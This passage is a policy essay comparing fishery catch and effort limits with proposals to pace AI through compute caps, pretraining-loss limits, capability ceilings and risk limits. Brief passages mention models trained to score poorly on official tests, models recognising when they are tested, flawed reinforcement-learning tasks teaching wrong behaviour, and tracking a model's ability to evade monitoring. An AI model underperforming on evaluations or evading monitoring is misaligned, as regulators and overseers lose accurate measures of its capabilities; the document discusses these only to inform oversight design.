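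Owners gained at least as much from better prices. After inflation, boats in the samples received an average of C$2.03 a pound in 1988, C$3.08 in 1991 and C$3.85 in 1994. The fleet caught 44% less halibut in 1991 than in 1988, which may explain part of the first increase. But the price kept rising as the catch recovered, probably because crews could now deliver fresh fish for most of the year.

Grafton, Squires and Fox (2000), in *Private Property and Economic Efficiency*, studied the same fishery from two years before the change to three years after it. They found that costs improved somewhat, but most boats still spent much more than the best-run boats to catch the same amount. They warn in the abstract that savings may take several years to appear and that restrictions on trading quota can limit them.

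Alaska introduced individual quotas in 1995, and its halibut season grew from a few days to more than eight months. Knapp reports in *Initial Effects of the Alaska Halibut IFQ Program* that the proportion of halibut sold fresh more than doubled, prices rose, and deaths in the fishery fell sharply. Just before the change, the Coast Guard handled 20 to 40 search-and-rescue cases a year. In 2007 it handled five, according to *Alaska Halibut and Sablefish Fixed Gear Individual Fishing Quota Program*.

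By 2014 Alaska had 73% fewer halibut boats and 44% fewer quota holders than when the programme began. Szymkowiak and colleagues do not credit the quotas with all of this. Managers cut the total catch over the programme's second decade, which gave owners another reason to pool their shares on fewer boats. Many of the boats that left also seem to have moved to other fisheries, much as some of Australia's northern prawn skippers moved to Queensland. The reform reduced fishing capacity for halibut by more than it reduced capacity overall.

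### Comparisons across many fisheries

Halibut may be unusually well suited to quotas because it is valuable, lives a long time, and is landed in a form that inspectors can easily weigh. Larger studies have examined whether quotas work as well in other fisheries.

The most influential study is *Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?* (2008) by Costello, Gaines and Lynham. It covers 11,135 fisheries between 1950 and 2003, of which 121 had adopted individual transferable quotas by the end of the period. A fishery counted as collapsed in any year when its catch was below 10% of its highest recorded level. By 2003, quota fisheries were about half as likely as the others to be collapsed.

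However, catch is a poor guide to how many fish are left. If a government cut the catch by 95% to let a stock recover, these data would show a collapse, while a fishery whose limit was far too high would look healthy until its last few years. Quota fisheries were also mostly in rich countries with good fisheries science, such as New Zealand and Iceland, so they differed from other fisheries in more than their use of quotas. Costello and colleagues tried to correct for such differences, for example by comparing similar fisheries, but they could not tell from catch data alone how well each fishery was run.

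The comparison also doesn't separate the effects of the two reforms. Every quota fishery in the study had a total catch limit, while many of the others had no limit. Some or all of the difference could therefore come from the total limit rather than from its division into shares.

*Effects of Management Tactics on Meeting Conservation Objectives for Western North American Groundfish Fisheries* supports that reading. Most stocks under a fleet-wide limit without individual shares also stayed within their conservation targets. How managers divided the total catch mattered less, as long as they followed scientific advice and enforced the limit. The comparison is weak for British Columbia, where nearly all the stocks already had individual shares, and it provides little evidence about places where managers ignore the science.

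A 2009 review by Chu found less favourable results for quotas than Costello and colleagues' study. Of 20 stocks whose fisheries had adopted individual transferable quotas, 12 grew afterwards, while the other eight kept declining despite the quotas. The review had no comparison group, so it can't show how the quotas affected the stocks.

Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith (2017), in *Catch shares slow the race to fish*, used a better method to study a narrower question, whether catch shares lengthen fishing seasons. They paired each of 39 American fisheries that adopted individual or group shares with a similar fishery that did not, then compared how the length of their seasons changed. Bad weather or a fall in prices that affected both fisheries in a pair would therefore not distort the result. Seasons became longer on average in the fisheries with shares, which suggests that the halibut result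 was not a fluke.

Boats leaving a quota fishery may move to the fishery chosen for comparison, which would shorten the season there and make the quotas look more effective than they were. The study also measures only the race to fish, and a fleet that fishes slowly can still take too many fish.

The evidence that individual catch shares reduce waste and danger at sea is therefore stronger than the evidence that they leave more fish in the water. This difference matters when using quotas as a model for limiting AI, because an AI limit would be meant to prevent harm, not to raise developers' profits.

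### Fish that nobody counts

An owner with a fixed quota wants to fill it with the most valuable fish. Suppose the quota is 10 tonnes. Half of each haul is large fish worth $4 a kilogram and half is small fish worth $2, and catching either costs 50 cents a kilogram. If the crew lands everything, it sells 10 tonnes for $30,000 and spends $5,000. If it throws the small fish overboard and keeps fishing until the quota is full of large ones, it earns $40,000 and spends $10,000. Dumping half the catch raises the profit from $25,000 to $30,000.

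The crew has then killed 20 tonnes of fish, but inspectors on the dock have weighed only 10. If it cost $1 to catch a kilogram, the crew would gain nothing by dumping. This practice, called high-grading, is therefore most tempting where fishing is cheap and prices differ a lot between sizes or qualities. Pope thinks it is less common when the whole fleet races for a shared limit, because crews do better to land everything they can. Individual shares may therefore lead to more dumping than the shared limits they replace.

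Crews also discard fish when a net brings up several species and they have used up their quota for one of them. Squires saw this problem in New England's separate catch limits. Managers in the Bering Sea and the Gulf of Alaska have dealt with it by closing a whole fishery when the fleet reaches its limit for one vulnerable species, such as halibut. Pope calls this draconian but effective, and notes that it depends on having observers aboard to count what comes up in the nets.

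The European Union banned discards altogether, but phased the ban in slowly. Holland (2018), in *Collective Rights–Based Fishery Management*, attributes the decision partly to a petition with more than 650,000 signatures that followed a television chef's programmes on the subject. A ban can make discards harder to measure. Scientists can send observers where discarding is legal, but crews who could be fined have a reason to do it where nobody is watching.

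In New Zealand, a crew that catches more than its quota may instead land and sell the extra fish, but must pay the government a set charge per kilogram, called the deemed value. Suppose the fish sells for $5 a kilogram. With a charge of $4.50, the crew keeps 50 cents, which might just cover the cost of bringing the fish ashore. If the charge were $3, crews might deliberately target fish they had no quota for. If it were $6, they would lose money on every kilogram they landed and would throw the fish back. Officials therefore have to keep the charge within a fairly narrow range and change it when prices change. Norway requires crews to land everything they catch, and pays them enough for illegal or unsaleable fish to cover the cost of landing it, but not enough to make it worth catching.

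Groups of fishers sometimes manage unwanted catch better than individuals do. The Bering Sea trawlers learned to avoid halibut after the government gave shares to cooperatives. According to Holland, their cooperative fined boats that caught too much halibut, and crews fitted nets with devices that let halibut escape and sorted the catch on deck so that more halibut went back alive. Halibut deaths then stayed well below the limit.

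### False reports and concentrated ownership

Some crews land more than their quota and don't report it. Others report one species as another, or say the fish came from a different area. Pope thinks this second kind of cheating may do more damage, because it corrupts the records of at least two stocks. Scientists use those records to estimate how many fish are left, so false reports this year can lead to a bad limit next year. When the limits keep changing for no apparent reason, fishers trust them less and cheat more.

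Critics also object to who owns the quota. By one estimate, eight companies control 80% of New Zealand's catch. In the Bering Sea crab fishery, quota owners have charged as much as 80% of the value of the crab to let someone else catch it. The first owners usually received their shares free, but young fishers must buy or rent theirs.

Alaska's managers tried to prevent consolidation in the halibut fishery by limiting how much quota one person could own and how much one boat could catch. These limits kept more small boats in the fishery, but Szymkowiak and colleagues note that the limits also prevented some of the savings a freer market would have brought.

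Concentrated quota ownership is unfair to newcomers and hard on small ports, but it does not necessarily harm the fish. An owner with a large, lasting share of a stock loses money if the stock declines. In New Zealand, quota owners have formed more than 30 associations, and an association backed by the owners of half the quota can make rules for all owners. Holland reports that many associations have told their members to leave part of their quota unused so the catch stays below the official limit. They do this partly because an official cut can be hard to reverse.

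### Why a catch limit that is too high does so much harm

A catch limit and an effort limit can be equally wrong at first and have very different results. Suppose a stock would level off at 100,000 tonnes if nobody fished it, and that each year it grows by

0.4 × B × (1 − B / 100,000)

where B is its size in tonnes. It grows fastest at 50,000 tonnes, when it adds 10,000 tonnes a year. A fleet that takes 20% of the stock each year can keep it at that level indefinitely.

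To set a catch limit, managers multiply that 20% by their estimate of the stock's size, B. If they believe the stock is 60,000 tonnes when it is really 50,000, they allow a catch of 12,000 tonnes. To set an effort limit, they divide the 20% by q, the fraction of the stock that one day of fishing removes. If they believe q is 0.02%, they allow 1,000 days. If q is really 0.024%, the fleet takes 24% of the 50,000 tonnes in the first year, which is also 12,000 tonnes.

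The table shows the size of the stock if managers leave each limit unchanged.

| Years later | Fixed catch of 12,000 tonnes | Fixed effort of 1,000 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50,000 tonnes | 50,000 tonnes |
| 5 | 39,500 | 43,500 |
| 10 | 24,100 | 41,400 |
| 13 | 6,400 | 40,800 |
| 14 | None left | 40,700 |

Under the effort limit, each day of fishing brings in fewer fish as the stock shrinks, so the total catch falls until the stock settles at about 40,000 tonnes. At that size it yields 9,600 tonnes a year, 4% below the maximum. Under the catch limit, the fleet can keep taking 12,000 tonnes a year however few fish remain, so it takes a larger share of the stock each year. For this reason, Squires, Maunder and colleagues conclude that governments may do more damage by setting a catch limit too high than by setting an effort limit too high.

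Managers usually revise a catch limit every year, and a good survey would reveal the decline long before the thirteenth year. A stock is in most danger when every new estimate repeats the same mistake. This can happen when effort creep keeps boats' daily catch high while the fish disappear. Better gear can therefore weaken a catch limit too, by causing scientists to overestimate the stock. Squires, Maunder and colleagues say there is "no free lunch" with technical change under either effort limits or catch limits.

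Canada's northern cod, off Newfoundland and Labrador, is the best-known example of a catch limit set too high. Canada set a limit every year during the 1980s and gave the big offshore companies individual shares of it. But its scientists overestimated how many cod were left because they relied partly on the catch rates of commercial trawlers, which stayed high while the stock shrank. When they corrected their estimates at the end of the decade, ministers cut the limit by less than the scientists advised. By 1992 so few cod remained that the government closed the fishery. The companies' shares gave them some reason to care about the future of the stock, but this did not prevent the collapse.

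Alaska's halibut also declined for more than a decade under individual quotas, partly because managers overestimated the stock. The quotas had ended the race to fish but did not correct this estimate. Managers kept cutting the catch limit, and the fishery did not collapse.

An effort limit gives managers more time to notice a mistake, but this advantage isn't permanent either. If the boats in the example became 2.6% more effective each year, in line with the usual estimates of effort creep, the fleet's yearly take would rise from 24% of the stock to 40% in about 20 years, which a stock with this growth rate can't survive.

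For some species, effort limits give hardly any protection. Herring and similar fish swim in dense shoals, and a boat with sonar can find the last few shoals almost as easily as the first. The daily catch stays high while the stock falls, so the fleet takes a growing proportion of the stock even without better equipment. Pope considers such stocks clearly unsuited to input controls.

Whether a catch limit or an effort limit works better also depends on how long the fish live. A halibut stock contains many age groups, so its size changes slowly and last year's estimate is still useful. Most squid live for about a year, and the number that survive to adulthood varies greatly from year to year. A catch limit based on last year's squid could be far too high or far too low, whereas under a limit on fishing days the catch rises and falls with the stock. Squires, Maunder and colleagues favour effort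 limits when managers are more uncertain about the size of the stock than about how much a day of fishing removes, and catch limits when the opposite is true.

### What quotas require

A quota system needs a reliable estimate of the stock, which is expensive because scientists have to send out survey ships and examine large samples of fish. Sampling a small stock costs about as much as sampling a large one, so the cost per tonne of fish is much higher for small stocks. In tropical waters, where one net may bring up dozens of species, Pope thinks it may be virtually impossible to manage each species with its own quota.

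Managers also have to count the catch. That is fairly easy when a few large boats land one species at a few ports, and very hard when thousands of small boats land fish on beaches. In the squid fishery around the Falkland Islands, crews transfer their catch to other ships at sea, where inspectors would have trouble weighing it. This is one reason the islands limit fishing effort instead of catch. A government can follow boats by satellite or count their traps for much less than it costs to put observers aboard.

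The third requirement is a limit low enough to restrict the catch. After years of overfishing, Mozambique introduced an output control, a total catch limit for shrimp on the Sofala Bank, but set it so high that the fleet never reached it. The government then adopted an input control, closing the fishery in January and February on the advice of the country's fisheries scientists. The shrimp recovered quickly, and fishing became profitable again. The government responded by issuing more licences, which caused a second decline.

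Australia's rock lobster fisheries also suggest that governments don't always adopt quotas because effort limits fail. Four of these fisheries moved from tradable traps to catch quotas. According to Squires, Maunder and colleagues, they did so mainly to escape the cost of ever more gear rules, not because managers had been unable to protect the lobsters. This explanation fits Western Australia better than South Australia, whose government was dissatisfied with how little its buy-out had reduced fishing.

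### The Faroe Islands go the other way

The Faroe Islands, a self-governing part of Denmark in the North Atlantic, replaced catch quotas with effort limits. They had introduced total allowable catches in 1994 to protect cod, haddock and saithe, but some fleets misreported their catches and the fishing industry soon rejected the system. Scientists also struggled to forecast the stocks, and because the same nets caught all three species, crews could not easily match their catch to a separate quota for each.

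In 1996 the government switched to limits on days at sea, after close consultation with the industry. It sorted boats into 11 groups with similar equipment and fishing habits, and estimated for each group how much of the stock a day of fishing removed. Owners could trade days with others in the same group. The government also closed spawning grounds, kept larger boats at least 12 miles from the coast, and let owners exchange one day of their allowance for three if they fished offshore, away from the cod and haddock.

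This effort limit was carefully designed and avoided several of the mistakes British Columbia had made with salmon. A few years later, Pope judged that it had reduced pressure on cod and haddock somewhat, but less than the government intended. The industry generally accepted it as the best available compromise. Even so, both stocks were in poor condition by the end of the 2000s.

Quotas would not necessarily have done better. The Faroese quotas lasted only two years, and false reports made them unreliable from the start. The government's alternative to an imperfect limit on fishing days was a catch limit that looked precise but rested on bad figures. Switching to limits on days solved the problem of dishonest reporting, since officials can see whether a boat is in port, but the government still allowed too much fishing.

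### Using both kinds of limit

Catch quotas give boat owners better incentives than effort limits do, but Squires, Maunder and colleagues think the better system depends on the fishery, because they also count the cost of surveys, monitoring and enforcement, and the risk of setting the total wrongly. The public usually pays these extra costs, so comparisons based on fishing companies' profits tend to leave them out. A fair comparison between limits on compute and limits on capability would also have to include the cost of testing models and the risk of misjudging them.

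Some governments combine catch limits and effort limits, in different ways. South Africa's south coast lobster fishery has a total catch limit, individual quotas and a limit on fishing days. Spanish trawlers that fish between France and Ireland used to have only a limit on days. They now have tradable catch quotas as well, and the government counts their effort in kilowatt-days, so a day at sea with a 600-kilowatt engine uses twice as much of the allowance as a day with a 300-kilowatt one. Some Australian lobster fisheries divide the total catch limit by the number of traps, so an owner's quota depends on how many traps they hold.

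A second limit can make up for a weakness in the first. If crews under a catch quota secretly dump fish, a cap on their days at sea restricts how much they can dump. If skippers with a limit on days buy better sonar, a catch limit restricts what they can gain from it. But a government that uses both must pay for two sets of inspections, and a second limit set too high adds expense without protecting any fish.

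The European Union relied mainly on catch limits in its Atlantic fisheries, backed by a programme to shrink the fleet. Member countries were only willing to accept yearly reductions smaller than the usual growth in boats' efficiency, so the programme could not reduce the fleet's real fishing power.

Sometimes one limit makes another unnecessary. Hawaii's swordfish boats catch sea turtles by accident, so managers capped both the number of turtles the fleet could catch and the number of times crews could set their lines. They eventually dropped the limit on line-setting because they considered it redundant. They could rely on the turtle cap because observers on every trip counted the turtles.

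## Forecasts and proposals for limiting AI by compute, capability or risk

Some proposals for slowing AI would cap the compute developers use. Others would stop developers from training models above a certain capability, and a few would limit the risk of disaster a developer may create. Regulators care most about risk, but compute is much easier to measure.

### Caps on training runs and tradable permits

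In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) proposes two hard caps. Developers could use at most 10²⁷ FLOP to train a model and could run it at no more than 10²⁰ operations a second, roughly the combined top speed of 100,000 H100 chips. The training cap was above the largest known runs when Aguirre proposed it, but training a leading model now takes about that much compute.

Better methods would weaken the first cap year by year, as they would any cap fixed in FLOP. The second cap restricts developers who try to make up for smaller training runs with run-time compute. But it limits only how fast a model works, so a developer could still run the model for longer.

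A government could instead cap the whole industry's training compute and divide the total into tradable permits, as fisheries managers divide a total catch. Suppose it allows 10²⁷ FLOP a year and gives each of five developers a permit for 2 × 10²⁶. If one developer would earn $300 million from using 10²⁶ FLOP and another would earn $100 million, the second could sell that much of its permit to the first for $200 million. Both would be $100 million better off, and the industry would use no more compute.

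However, a developer that bought all five permits could train one model with five times as much compute as anyone could have used without trading. It makes little difference to a cod stock which boat lands a tonne of fish, but compute is more dangerous when one developer puts all of it into a single model. Tradable permits would therefore also need a cap on each training run.

### Capping the compute that improves models

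The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants to limit the share of compute that companies use to make their models more capable. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give the example of a company that uses 64% of its compute for this and 19% to serve customers. Under their plan, a company could use only a small share, such as 15%, to improve capabilities, and would use the rest to serve customers or do safety research.

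The cap covers training, experiments, data preparation, and any AI systems that help with these tasks. A developer therefore couldn't get around it by moving chips from training to experiments, or by replacing human researchers with AI. The developer could still hire more people, buy data from outsiders, and look for more efficient methods.

To enforce the cap, each company would log every computing job, and AI systems and staff would sort the jobs into categories for an outside auditor to check. The plan's website, also called *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), suggests that companies publish the totals every two weeks, along with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects they classified as unrelated to capabilities.

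Dean and Larsen concede that this basic version would not withstand companies determined to cheat. They think stricter auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, a company with a 15% cap might be using 21%, or 40% more than the rules allow. They worry most about companies computing outside their own systems and staff labeling capabilities research as something else. They also admit that capabilities research is hard to define precisely. Officials in British Columbia had similar trouble with tonnage, even though a ship's hold is much easier to measure.

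*Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026), a policy writer's survey of proposals for limiting AI, suggests that input limits are fairly easy to game. Leicht still expects politicians to turn to them, perhaps in cruder forms, if AI progress starts to frighten voters before anyone has worked out a better policy.

### How long the delays would last

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build ever better AI systems, by about a year. Lifland, a colleague of theirs, has published a table of estimates for weaker measures, including Anthropic's decision to delay one pretraining run by six weeks. The table also includes waiting periods, during which a company may not use a new, more capable model to develop its successors.

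| Measure | Estimated delay | What it delays |
|---|---|---|
| 15% cap on compute for capabilities, from January 2027 | About a year | An intelligence explosion |
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days, from January 2027 | About 2 months | AI that fully automates AI research |
| The same waiting period | 3.5 to 5 months | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
| Waiting period of 14 days, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks | The same two milestones |
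| One pretraining run delayed by six weeks | 2 to 3 days | Dangerous capabilities |

We should expect a large difference between the cap and the six-week delay, because the cap is a lasting rule and the delay happens once, at one company. It is more surprising that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by so little. One reason is that Anthropic's researchers keep working during the delay. If efficiency triples each year, methods improve by about 13% in six weeks, and the delayed run benefits from that. The company can also use the idle chips for experiments or for further training of existing models. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates how much the delay postpones dangerous capabilities.

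These are median results with wide ranges, and they come from a group that already favours compute caps. They also depend on how easily developers can replace compute in research. The group tests such policies in a forecasting model first published in December 2025. In that model, coding work is a poor substitute for compute, so extra coders can raise the number of useful experiments only up to a ceiling. The model also includes "research taste", or skill at choosing which experiments to run. Better taste gets more out of each experiment, so it can partly make up for a shortage of compute.

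A simpler calculation shows how much the elasticity of substitution matters. Suppose a company has to cut its research compute from 64% of its total to 15%, and keeps the same human researchers. With the weights used earlier for AI research, 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute, the speed of research falls as follows:

| Elasticity of substitution | Research speed after the cut |
|---|---|
| 2 | 59% |
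| 1 | 52% |
| 0.5 | 40% |
| 0 | 23% |

If AI systems do all of the research, the cap cuts labour and compute in the same proportion, because the AI systems run on the same capped chips. Research then slows to 23% of its old speed, whatever the elasticity. So as companies automate more of their research, substitution weakens this kind of cap less, provided that auditors can find all the chips.

A cap on the share of compute used for research also allows more research compute whenever a company buys more chips. If a company's total compute grows fourfold in a year, 15% of the new total equals 60% of the old one, which is nearly as much research compute as the company had before the cap. This suggests a delay of about a year, close to Larsen and Dean's estimate. If total compute only doubled each year, the delay would be about two years.

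Larsen and Dean do not think one year would be enough to make AI safe, and want governments to use it to negotiate something more durable. Lifland thinks safety will require many years of slower progress, much longer than America's lead over China, and so will probably require an agreement between the two countries. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) points out that an American limit would also slow China somewhat, because Chinese developers would have less capable models to learn from and fewer new methods to steal. DeepSeek's researchers estimated that what they learn from American models is worth three to six months of progress, which supports the point but also suggests the effect is modest.

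Waiting periods limit the quality of AI labour rather than the amount of compute, so a company could respond by running many more copies of an older model. A cap on research compute would prevent this. elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, consider caps about as good as waiting periods or slightly better, and would ideally use both. A cap slows research immediately, while they expect most of a waiting period's benefits to come in the longer term.

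### A common limit on pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist suggested limiting the output of pretraining, the first stage of training. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposes that AI companies compare their models by pretraining loss or by perplexity, an equivalent measure. They would agree not to go below a certain loss until they had reached some milestone in understanding and monitoring their models.

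To calculate the loss, researchers give a model a text it has not seen and record the probability p that it assigned to each token that actually came next:

loss = −(1/n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities to appear at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.7, but doesn't know what they will be. A loss of 0.7 gives a perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) of about 2, which means that the model is on average about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

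A loss limit has a clear advantage over a compute cap because it stays equally strict when training becomes more efficient. If a developer learns to reach the same loss with half the compute, a compute cap becomes half as strict. With a loss limit, regulators would not have to guess how fast pretraining methods were improving or lower the limit every year to keep up. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee who prefers loss to compute because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from more efficient use of compute.

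Companies would first have to measure loss in the same way. Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's do, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, so that the negative logarithms of their token probabilities add up to 1,050 for each. A model that splits the passage into 1,500 tokens has a loss of 0.70 per token, while one that splits it into 2,100 has a loss of 0.50. If the law banned models with a loss below 0.60, only the second would be illegal. Measuring loss per byte, as Magic did, removes this difference, and OpenAI staff quickly replied that such an adjustment would be easy. Davidmanheim complains that a company proposing a common rule should not leave it to rivals to explain why the rule needs adjusting to be fair.

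The companies would also need to use the same test text, and only OpenAI has the private code that OpenAI used. Larsen, Lifland and Westover think an independent body could easily assemble a shared collection (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026). That body would have to keep the text secret, because a model that had seen it in training would get an artificially low loss.

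Deciding what the limit should be is harder. Some of any text is unpredictable, so loss can't fall to zero, and nobody knows how low it can go. Mowshowitz quotes the AI critic Eliezer Yudkowsky, who observed that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. By contrast, a fisheries manager who sets a catch limit has an estimate of how many fish can be caught without depleting the stock.

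### Kaplan's three objections

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve and praised loss as a research tool, but found three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

The first is that loss does not measure the gains from later training. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives Kaplan's main example. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 but scores only 137 points on Anthropic's capability index, compared with 149 for o3, so a loss limit would have stopped the less capable model first.

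Developers could also deliberately raise a model's measured loss without making the model worse. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to every word containing the letter, so its loss is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would easily catch that trick, and could look for subtler ones by inspecting the training data or by briefly training the model further to see whether hidden abilities emerge. They would have more trouble with a company that changed its training method for good reasons and got a worse loss as a side effect.

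Kaplan's last objection is that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. In reinforcement learning, models learn from thousands of practice tasks, and if a task rewards the wrong behaviour, the model learns it. According to 凤凰网科技, Anthropic has evidence that flawed tasks contributed to some recent incidents. Alaska's limit on boat length created a similar danger when captains responded by cutting the bows off their boats, which made the boats less seaworthy.

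### How much a loss limit would slow progress

The first of these objections can be tested on models whose weights are public. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, took 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and fitted a simple equation:

capability score = a + b × loss + c × release date

The score is the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the loss is measured on each model before its later training and adjusted for differences in how models split text. The number c is how much scores rise each year among models with the same loss, which Ivanov estimates at 6.9 points. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so about 52% of the progress would have continued without any fall in loss (95% confidence interval, 35 to 75%). The result hardly changed when Ivanov measured loss on web text instead of code.

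This is the equivalent of effort creep for a loss limit, and it is fast. A limit that held loss constant would at most halve the speed of progress if the leading closed models behaved the same way. Ivanov doubts we can count on that, and notes that halving the pace might still be worthwhile.

The estimate may also understate how fast scores would rise under a limit. The companies in the sample were free to improve pretraining, so they had less reason to put all their money into later stages. A limit would give them that reason, much as individual shares gave Bering Sea skippers a reason to avoid halibut. But later training may stop producing large gains without better pretrained models to build on. Larsen and colleagues consider it plausible that existing pretrained models are good enough for developers to build an AI that automates AI research. If they are right, a loss limit alone might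 come too late.

### Limits on what finished models can do

A limit based on tests of the finished model would count the gains from later training. Kaplan suggests tracking a model's loss, its overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. Leicht discusses speed limits, which would cap how much AI can progress in a given period. For example, a regulator could let the best score on the Epoch index rise by no more than eight points a year.

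AI companies now advertise high test scores, but under a limit based on test scores they would want low ones. A skipper can misreport the weight of a catch but can't change it, whereas a developer could lower the score itself by preparing a model badly for the official test, or by training it to do poorly there and well elsewhere. Lifland and colleagues would include some secret tests in the index to make this harder. Pachocki expects models to get better at recognising when they are being tested, so a score could be misleading even if the company had done nothing wrong.

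An index also averages many skills, so two models with the same score could differ greatly in how much they would help someone make a biological weapon. A regulator could set a separate limit for each dangerous skill, but training tends to improve many skills at once, much as a trawl net catches several species together. A developer that reached its limit in biology might have to stop training altogether or find a way to remove that skill from the model.

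### Progress stored up under a limit

Under a limit on pretraining, companies could use the waiting time to find better training methods, a problem that Lorica reports Anthropic raised. Suppose a limit holds models at the same level for a year while training efficiency triples and companies quadruple their compute. When the limit ends, a developer can train a model with 12 times as much effective compute as before, gaining a year's worth of progress in a single training run.

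Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, calls this a software overhang, and worries that spies could steal the unused methods for use in countries without a limit. Lifland would therefore rather slow research itself than only delay training runs.

Slowing research also creates an overhang. A company that had kept its capabilities work to 15% of its compute could go back to 64% and more than quadruple its research compute almost immediately. A waiting period leaves a company with a better model that it has not yet used for research. These overhangs are probably less abrupt than an overhang of finished methods, because the company would still have to do the research that the limit had prevented.

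Larsen and colleagues accept that nearly every way of slowing AI creates some overhang, but they do not think this makes a loss limit a bad idea. A later burst of progress makes a limit harmful overall only if the burst does more harm than the delay did good. Governments can also lift a limit gradually, or keep it. They would have to resist companies with strong reasons to want it gone, much as managers of overbuilt fishing fleets have had to resist owners with loans to repay.

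### Limits on the risk itself

Loss and capability matter to a regulator mainly because they are signs of danger. Lifland and colleagues therefore consider a limit on risk ideal, if governments could manage it well. Independent assessors would estimate the chance that a company's work leads to a catastrophe, and the government would set the maximum chance allowed. They give the example of a limit of 1% a month on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster.

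Such a rule would reward safety directly. A company could use a training method that was ten times less efficient but safer, and the assessors would count the lower risk in its favor. It could also build more capable models whenever it had a convincing case that they were safe. A compute cap is the same for careful and careless developers, so it gives neither a reason to choose the safer method.

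However, a risk of 1% a month is high, and adds up to about 11% over a year. If the limit applied separately to each of five companies, and their risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe within a year would be about 45%. A government would need to set a total risk limit for the whole industry, as fisheries managers set a total catch for a stock, and then work out each company's share.

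It would also be very hard to tell whether the assessors were right. The chance of a year passing without a catastrophe is 89% if the real risk is 1% a month, and 99% if it is 0.1% a month, so one such year would be almost no evidence about which figure is correct. Scientists who misjudge a fish stock, by contrast, can discover their mistake in a later survey.

Amodei puts risk assessment first among five principles for legislation. As Lifland quotes him, companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and the government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Lifland supports both measures because the alternative is to trust companies to judge their own risks, but he expects constant disputes over the results and considers limits on research compute more promising for now. Lifland and colleagues also warn that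 an incompetent or malicious government could more easily misuse a limit on risk, because judgements of risk are subjective.

### What would count as the catch

Fisheries managers who adopted quotas knew what to count, even when they had trouble counting it. For AI, the catch could be any of several things:

| Possible catch | Earliest useful measurement | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | During the training run | Gains from later training |
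| Scores on capability tests | At intervals during training | Abilities that the tests don't bring out |
| What people can do with the model and its tools | During trials with users | Better ways of using it that people find later |
| Assessed risk | Before training starts | Dangers that the assessors don't foresee |

Inspectors usually weigh fish when a boat lands them. The closest equivalent for a model is its public release, but by then its developer may have used it for months, and thieves may already have copied it. Amodei's proposed assessments at the start of training and before internal use would come early enough, and are more like putting an observer on the boat than weighing fish on the dock.

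Despite its faults, loss could give early warning, because developers can measure it throughout a training run and, as Kaplan notes, researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. A regulator could ask for the expected loss before approving a run, then test the model's abilities during the later stages. The capability of the finished model is probably still the best counterpart of the catch in fisheries, since it is more closely tied to the danger than loss is and easier to check than risk.

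Someone would also have to do the weighing. A company knows its own models best but has an interest in the result. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes publishing how much of its AI research is done by AI systems, how well people oversee those systems, and how it divides its compute. Evaluators from several outside organisations would work inside the company and monitor the figures.

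When METR assessed Anthropic under this arrangement, it could state its main conclusions freely and disclose whether they depended on the redacted evidence. But even the researchers who saw that evidence thought much of it could be interpreted in several ways. Redactions are tolerable in a voluntary report, but if a government could halt a billion-dollar training run because of such an assessment, its own officials would need to see the evidence, and the company would need some way to appeal.

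### Why capability can't be divided into shares

Owners can trade catch quotas without harming the stock because the total stays the same when one lands less and another lands more.

A ceiling on capability can't be traded in this way, because it applies separately to every model. Suppose a regulator forbids any model that scores above 180 on an index. Ten models that each score 18 do not add up to one that scores 180, and a developer that stops at 150 does not leave 30 points for someone else. If a developer were allowed to pay to exceed the ceiling, the result would be a model that the regulator considered too dangerous.

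Compute can be divided and traded because amounts of it can be added together. But compute is an input, so a market in compute permits would not give developers the incentives that catch quotas give skippers. A developer with a fixed amount of compute would still want to build the most capable model it could. Trading would lower the cost of obeying the limit and move compute to the companies that could earn the most with it, which may also be closest to building something dangerous.

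Risk is easier to divide among companies than capability. The combined risk from small independent risks is roughly their sum, so a government that accepted a total risk of 1% a year could allow each of five companies a risk of 0.2%. It could also let companies trade these allowances, so that one that found a safer way to train its models could sell the part it no longer needed. In theory, such allowances come closest to a fishing quota, because they would reward companies for reducing the harm itself. But assessors would have to distinguish a risk of 0.2% from one of 0.3%, which nobody can do today.

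### Adjusting compute limits by measured capability

Lifland and colleagues also propose combining an input control with an output measurement, as some fisheries combine limits on fishing days with catch limits. For example, companies would have to spend at least 70% of their compute on serving outside customers and at least 25% on safety research, leaving at most 5% for everything else. The government would measure how fast models were improving and change these minimums if progress was too fast or too slow.

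Companies would have to publish nearly all of the code and results from projects in the 25%, so auditors would not have to decide whether each project was really safety research. A company that secretly used this compute to improve its models would be giving its rivals the improvements, which would remove most of the reason to do it.

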